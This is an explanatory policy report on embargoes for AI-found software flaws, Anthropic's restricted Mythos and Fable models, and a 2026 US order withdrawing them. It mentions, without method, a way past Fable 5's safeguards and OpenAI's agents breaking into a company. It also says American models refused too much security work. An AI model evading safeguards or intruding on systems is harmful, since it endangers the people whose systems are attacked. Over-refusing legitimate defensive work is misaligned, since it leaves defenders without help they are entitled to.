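If Mythos Preview found a serious flaw and Anthropic reported it on 7 April, a patch would be ready on 21 April, based on Anthropic's average of two weeks. Landolt and colleagues estimated that customers take about nine weeks to install a patch, so the last of them would be safe on 23 June, two weeks after Fable 5 came out. Real delays can be longer, because this example allows no time for checking the report or for a busy maintainer. In October, the magazine that published Poireault's article had reported that exploited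 flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the ratings company Moody's.

Attackers are much faster once somebody has published a demonstration of an attack. A CyberScoop commentary, *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), cites data from the security company CrowdStrike for January to June. Where a public demonstration existed, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed came within 48 hours of the demonstration's publication. The figure covers only flaws that were attacked, so it doesn't show what share of all published flaws are attacked that quickly. But an organisation that approves updates once a month will often be too late for the flaws that attackers choose.

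### The case for opening up and the case for waiting

Anthropic justified waiting by arguing that releasing such a model without strong safeguards would soon make it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Patches take time to write and longer to install, so a sudden increase in the number of capable attackers would hit many people who had no chance to prepare. The figures on installation support this argument, as does the workload of maintainers, who would get even more reports if everyone could search their code with the strongest model.

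OpenAI put more weight on reaching many defenders quickly, and relied on identity checks and monitoring to keep attackers out. Anthropic accepted much of this reasoning, and by May it thought public models could already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Every week of restriction leaves most defenders with weaker tools while rivals catch up. In late August more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, published a letter warning that defenders had limited time to prepare before AI-enabled attacks became widespread. More than 200 have now signed. The CyberScoop commentary agrees with the warning but notes that the letter sets no deadlines or measurable targets, and that several signatories sell the defences it recommends.

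Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) objects that restriction also turns AI companies into a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders get the best tools. A longer wait extends that power. VulnCheck doubts that the flaws Anthropic found are of much use to attackers, which also weakens the case for waiting.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens during the wait. Each extra month makes the eventual release safer if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities and install patches. But if they are already working at full capacity, an extra month produces about 100 more open-source patches while everybody outside the programme has no access to the model. Sharing only the model's findings, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), avoids some of this conflict, but the fixes still take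 time to apply.

A developer could also announce a model's release date in advance, as OpenSSL does before an important update. If Anthropic had announced the date of Fable 5 a month ahead, companies could have arranged staff and postponed other work. Even maintainers without early access could have prepared, and attackers could not have learned where to look from the date alone.

### What has happened since June

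The available figures can't show whether Fable 5's release caused more attacks. CrowdStrike's data end in June, so nearly all predate the release. Lbath and colleagues found no rise in flaws exploited on or before the day they were published, but their figures stop in mid-July, before GLM 5.3 was released. There is also little reason to expect a large effect from Fable 5, because its safeguards block most security work and the government's order interrupted access within weeks.

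VulnCheck, which has tracked the flaws that Claude found, had linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of all those catalogued in 2026. It knew of attacks on two. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in Ghost, a program for running websites, by May, and reports of attacks on a flaw in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a file-sharing program, came in October. Two cases are too few to show a trend.

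The low number could mean that the danger was exaggerated, as VulnCheck argues, or that the head start worked and maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers got to them. The count also covers only flaws that somebody has published and credited to Anthropic. The ledger hides the names of the others, so if attackers are using one of the 4,458 with no known patch, VulnCheck may be unable to connect the attack to Anthropic's finding.

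The evidence on early members is also incomplete. Anthropic said in October that Glasswing's partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Its open-source scans added about 5,500, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. The partner count comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. The count also covers verified flaws, and partners may have repaired far fewer.

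One partner, a bank, reported that Mythos Preview helped it detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single case that Anthropic chose to publicise, and it did not involve patching. In Mosk's comparison, which is stronger evidence, attackers exploited about as many flaws in members' products after the launch as before. On 8 October Anthropic itself wrote that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

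August is a better test than June because GLM 5.3 gave attackers a capable model without a developer's filters. If early access helped, attacks since then should have risen less for Glasswing's members than for similar companies outside it. The companies that signed the August letter urged security firms to measure how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. If security firms published those figures separately for members and non-members, readers could compare the two groups, although the members were larger and better staffed from the start.

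## Governments as recipients and gatekeepers

Some government agencies defend computers or warn the public, so they have reason to want news of a flaw, or access to a model, before everyone else. Governments can also use the law to decide who else gets early access. Officials have mostly complained of being told about embargoed flaws too late. The US government went much further with AI models in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer in one evening.

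### Late warnings to governments

Intel told US-CERT, the US government's response team, about Meltdown and Spectre only on 3 January 2018, the day they became public. ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* reports Intel's explanation that nobody had exploited the flaws and that it believed it was following accepted practice, which aims to keep usable details from spreading before fixes exist. Current and former officials were concerned because the flaws might have affected national security.

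The absence of attacks is a weak reason to withhold a warning, because a warning is most useful before attacks begin. US-CERT couldn't have written new microcode, but it could have prepared accurate advice. Manion thought the companies could have told the US government sooner, at least to reduce the surprise. Organisations that were unprepared for the news put a lot of effort into understanding Meltdown and Spectre, possibly neglecting more urgent problems.

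Manion also gave reasons besides the risk of a leak why vendors hesitate to tell governments early. A government may be the vendor's customer, its regulator or both, so telling one government early can look unfair to other customers. A company that sells worldwide also has to decide which governments to tell. If Intel had told the US government, it would have needed a reason not to tell the French or Chinese government.

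Vendors could give early notice only to governments they trust to keep the secret and use it for defence. Microsoft had such a scheme, which gave qualified governments five days' notice. Under that scheme, governments would have heard about Meltdown and Spectre on 4 January, five days before the planned publication but one day after the flaws became public. A longer notice period would have informed them before the leak, but it would also have given any spies in those governments longer to use the flaws.

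Manion doubted that one global coordinator could handle nearly every case involving many vendors. He suggested either a more formal network of national response teams that agree to keep embargoes, or private bodies independent of any one government. CERT/CC already shared some reports with coordinators in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands.

### Compulsory reporting in China and the EU

Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies that supply network products to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher can therefore report a Windows flaw to Microsoft, but apparently not to a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC.

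Western companies and researchers fear that the ministry passes these reports to state hackers, who could use the flaws before patches exist. If a company covered by the rule is included in a 90-day embargo, the ministry would have the details 88 days before the public. Xen's list, which includes Alibaba and Huawei, normally gives members two weeks' notice, so the ministry could have the details 12 days before the public.

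The evidence that this happens is circumstantial. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that the rule had probably contributed to the growing use of unknown flaws by groups in China. In 2025 it restricted MAPP, its early-warning scheme for security companies, for members in countries that require such reports. But the growing use of unknown flaws could have other causes, and nobody has publicly traced a particular attack to a report that the ministry received.

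Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required product makers to report flaws, but only those that attackers are already exploiting (and severe security incidents). The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them on to other member states where the product is sold, but can delay this in exceptional cases.

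While the EU was drafting the law, security experts objected that dozens of agencies would learn of unpatched flaws, and that a spy agency might use them or a thief might steal them. The danger is real but smaller than under the Chinese rule, because at least one attacker already knows about each flaw reported to the EU. The EU law also covers far fewer flaws. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic's models and knew of attacks that used two of them. If both rules had covered all the affected products, the Chinese ministry would have received 442 reports and the EU two.

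### Agencies with and without Mythos Preview

When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners in April 2026, it briefed CISA, which helps defend banks, power plants and other critical infrastructure. But CISA did not get the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 21 April. By then the outsiders from the private online forum had been using it for two weeks. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* asked why a programme meant to strengthen defences had left the agency out.

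Other agencies did have access. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing the model, and British officials had access through the UK's AI Security Institute. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 19 April reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and also protects sensitive US systems, was using it. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. The department was arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

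It isn't clear why CISA was excluded. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency gained full access around 10 June but had no clear guidance from the White House on using it. The forum members had gained access about two months earlier. CPO Magazine cites anonymous sources who say that a CISA team used Mythos to scan government software and found many flaws.

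In an embargo, CISA would be notified late because it doesn't make the faulty products. It had a stronger claim to the model than to early notice of a flaw, because it could use the model on government systems straight away. It also couldn't rely on Glasswing's partners to tell it what they had found, because their contracts at first restricted sharing. Representative Josh Gottheimer had asked Anthropic to cancel those terms, and his office welcomed the company's decision to do so.

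### The directive of 12 June

The government was also uneasy about who else had Mythos. In the spring officials approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic wanted to admit, many of them foreign. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having links to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing The Washington Post, describes the loss of trust that followed. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

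A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5 on 9 June and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The table combines that article's timeline with later announcements.

| When (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon tells senior officials of a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
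| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for all customers |
| 26 June | Commerce lets Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

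The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model without government permission, wherever they lived. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut out everyone.

### Reasons and objections

David Sacks, who advised the administration on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the way past the safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when it refused. At least five companies besides Amazon had contacted officials. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Another official said that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration so that the government could harden its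 own security first.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the danger. It considered the reported problem narrow and said other public models had the same level of capability. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total helping to test the safeguards, without finding a method that unlocked a broad range of attacks. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make perfect safeguards, and argued that recalling a model over one narrow gap would set a standard that would nearly stop developers from releasing new ones. It still thought governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

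A gap in a model's safeguards is itself a flaw, and Amazon had first reported one to Anthropic, as is usual. Anthropic had 90 minutes before the government acted, rather than the usual 90 days.

A good argument for a shorter limit in this case is that a developer can take a hosted model offline and repair it, whereas nobody can recall an operating system from millions of computers while its maker writes a patch. The pause deprives users of the model, but it stops the misuse at once. This argument depends on a repair being possible, and Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's findings, wrote that every available fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

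### Is answering a prompt an export?

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. The Commerce Department applied this rule to the two models with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation. The department had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible and noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

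His analysis depends on what the government was controlling. A model's weights are technology in the ordinary sense, but customers never receive them. Some of its answers might count as controlled information if they help someone build attack tools. It is far from clear that using a model over the internet is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote use, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

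Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but its order covered foreigners from every country. The export rules also generally require a "release" that reveals the technology, and a customer sees only the model's answers. Commerce could reply that customers can use distillation to extract a model's skill from those answers, but the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the US a finished program as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

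A legal technology company sued on 23 June. In August, five senators were still asking the administration which legal authorities it meant to use for such restrictions.

### The security experts' letter

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. It had more than 40 signatures by 14 June and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories included security executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes their argument that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Attackers could get similar help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models or the Chinese model Kimi 2.7.

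Stamos feared a lasting effect on research, telling Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Developers might respond by removing skills that defenders already relied on.

SC Media also reports two critics of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the government's order, but complained that some signatories had earlier described Mythos as a threat and were now playing down what it could do. Zack Korman, co-founder of the security company Embroidery, thought the letter's claims contradicted each other, because if other models are just as good, losing Fable 5 should hurt defenders as little as it hurts attackers.

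Korman's objection is strong for Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked so much security work that even the signatories called them a source of humour. It is weaker for Mythos 5, which the order also took from vetted defenders although the reported problem concerned the public model. According to Stamos, only the Mythos models could build complete attacks unaided. But Korman pointed out that most defenders had never had access to Mythos.

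The two sides needed to settle how much more Fable 5 could do without its safeguards than the models attackers already had. As a rough calculation, suppose half of Glasswing's about 200 members lost Mythos 5 for 14 days and the other half for 18, a total of 3,200 days of use. If one day of an attacker's use does as much harm as 1,000 days of a defender's use does good, preventing four days of attackers' use was enough to justify the order. But the order prevented nothing if attackers could switch to an equally good model.

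Moussouris thought the government's response was out of proportion to Amazon's report. She had better grounds for an opinion than people who hadn't read the report, although she was shown it by Anthropic. The administration hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders check its view.

### Approved partners and the end of the controls

Talks between Anthropic and the government had reached an impasse by 16 June, but ten days later a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that an annex to the letter listed more than 100 American companies and agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. In April Anthropic had chosen the recipients and consulted the government, but now the government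 had to approve them. Officials in Europe and other allied countries were frustrated that their access depended on Washington.

*Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the US government had approved. OpenAI did so at the administration's request, with no formal order needed this time, and planned a wider release within weeks. One person familiar with the June dispute had already described the result as "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would avoid opposing the White House.

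Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Newsday reports that Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the federal government had approved, so the government still decided who could use it after the formal controls ended.

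Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic also promised to give the government future models to test before release. It would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of gaps in a model's safeguards, and on agreed ways to respond. Software companies have long rated ordinary flaws this way. If such a scale had existed in June, the two sides could at least have debated how severe the gap was under shared criteria, rather than questioning each other's seriousness.

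The five senators wanted more than voluntary arrangements. In their letter of 3 August (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), they accepted that the security concerns might have been real but called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked who decides and how officials distinguish an isolated gap from an unacceptable danger. They also asked whether a company gets notice, a chance to present evidence and an appeal, the last of which Xen's volunteers had offered rejected applicants for years.

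### Withdrawing a model from everyone

No government could have done the same to the Meltdown embargo. If officials had decided in November 2017 that Google and Microsoft shouldn't know about the flaws, they might have ordered the companies to keep quiet, but the engineers would still have known about the flaws and could have gone on protecting their own systems. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were shut down less than five hours after the directive arrived.

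Defenders kept the results they had already saved, and some still had the older Mythos Preview, but they could no longer use the newest model, Mythos 5, to check new code or test patches. GovConWire cites a report that parts of the NSA were also cut off from Mythos 5, although the agency had reportedly been pushing for export controls since before Fable 5 came out.

A single government order can make a developer cut off every defender who depends on it, using the same controls that let it shut out a thief. A company can protect itself by keeping a second supplier, but a government can restrict several American suppliers at once. An open model running on the company's own computers is safer in this respect because nobody can switch it off remotely.

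The senators worried that this would drive customers to Chinese models. In July the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into used a Chinese model for its investigation, because American models refused too much of the work. Those refusals came from the developers' safeguards rather than a government order, but both give defenders a reason to choose tools that nobody can withdraw. Attackers have the same reason, and an order to an American developer doesn't affect the open models they may be using.

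### Gold Eagle

In July the US government also began coordinating the handling of flaws that AI models find. On 2 June President Trump had ordered a clearinghouse for this, in the executive order that also set up voluntary government reviews of new models. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse's launch on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it, with help from CISA, the Defense Department, infrastructure companies and open-source projects.

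The Gold Eagle clearinghouse takes in reports of flaws and checks that they are real. Government and company engineers then decide which to fix first and work on the patches. Gold Eagle also tries to stop several organisations from searching for or fixing the same flaw, which could save effort now that AI produces so many duplicates. Officials said it would also use Mythos and other companies' models to search for flaws.

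Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, home of CERT/CC, helped build the system that receives Gold Eagle's vulnerability reports, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that at launch the administrators were still working out how to distribute the flaws without leaks. The project also relied on a 2015 law on sharing security information that was due to expire in September. An official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress didn't renew the law.

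A clearinghouse for unfixed flaws adds a new target without removing the old ones. Suppose 500 maintainers each have ten unfixed flaws on file and a 1% chance per year of a break-in. Thieves get 50 flaws a year on average. If a clearinghouse also holds all 5,000 and has the same 1% chance, the average rises to about 100, and in one year out of 100 the thieves get everything. The clearinghouse is worthwhile only if it speeds up repairs enough to make up for the extra risk. It might well do so, because maintainers are short of people and it can lend them engineers. But the launch announcement gave no patch figures, so outsiders can't yet compare the clearinghouse's record with Anthropic's.

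The executive order includes the NSA's director among the officials who make up the clearinghouse, according to the law firm Steptoe. The NSA knows a great deal about software flaws and can help find them, but it also breaks into foreign systems. Foreign vendors may therefore see Gold Eagle much as American vendors see the Chinese ministry. The comparison is only partly fair, because the White House presents Gold Eagle as a partnership with industry, while China makes reporting compulsory. A rule that the NSA may use the reports only for defence would reassure vendors more, especially if an outside body could check that the agency followed it.

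### Reviewing members for the top tier

The US government also helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access, the tier for authorised attacks on critical infrastructure. This help is useful because government agencies may know of an applicant's ties to a hostile state when Anthropic does not. Most defenders don't need this tier, so the joint review affects far fewer of them than the June order did.

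The US government's opinion matters more to the defenders it affects than it would in an embargo. A grid operator that has been told about a flaw can act on it whatever the government later decides, but a team that relies on Specialized Access needs the government's goodwill to gain access and possibly to keep it. A foreign team also has little influence over a US agency that delays its application.
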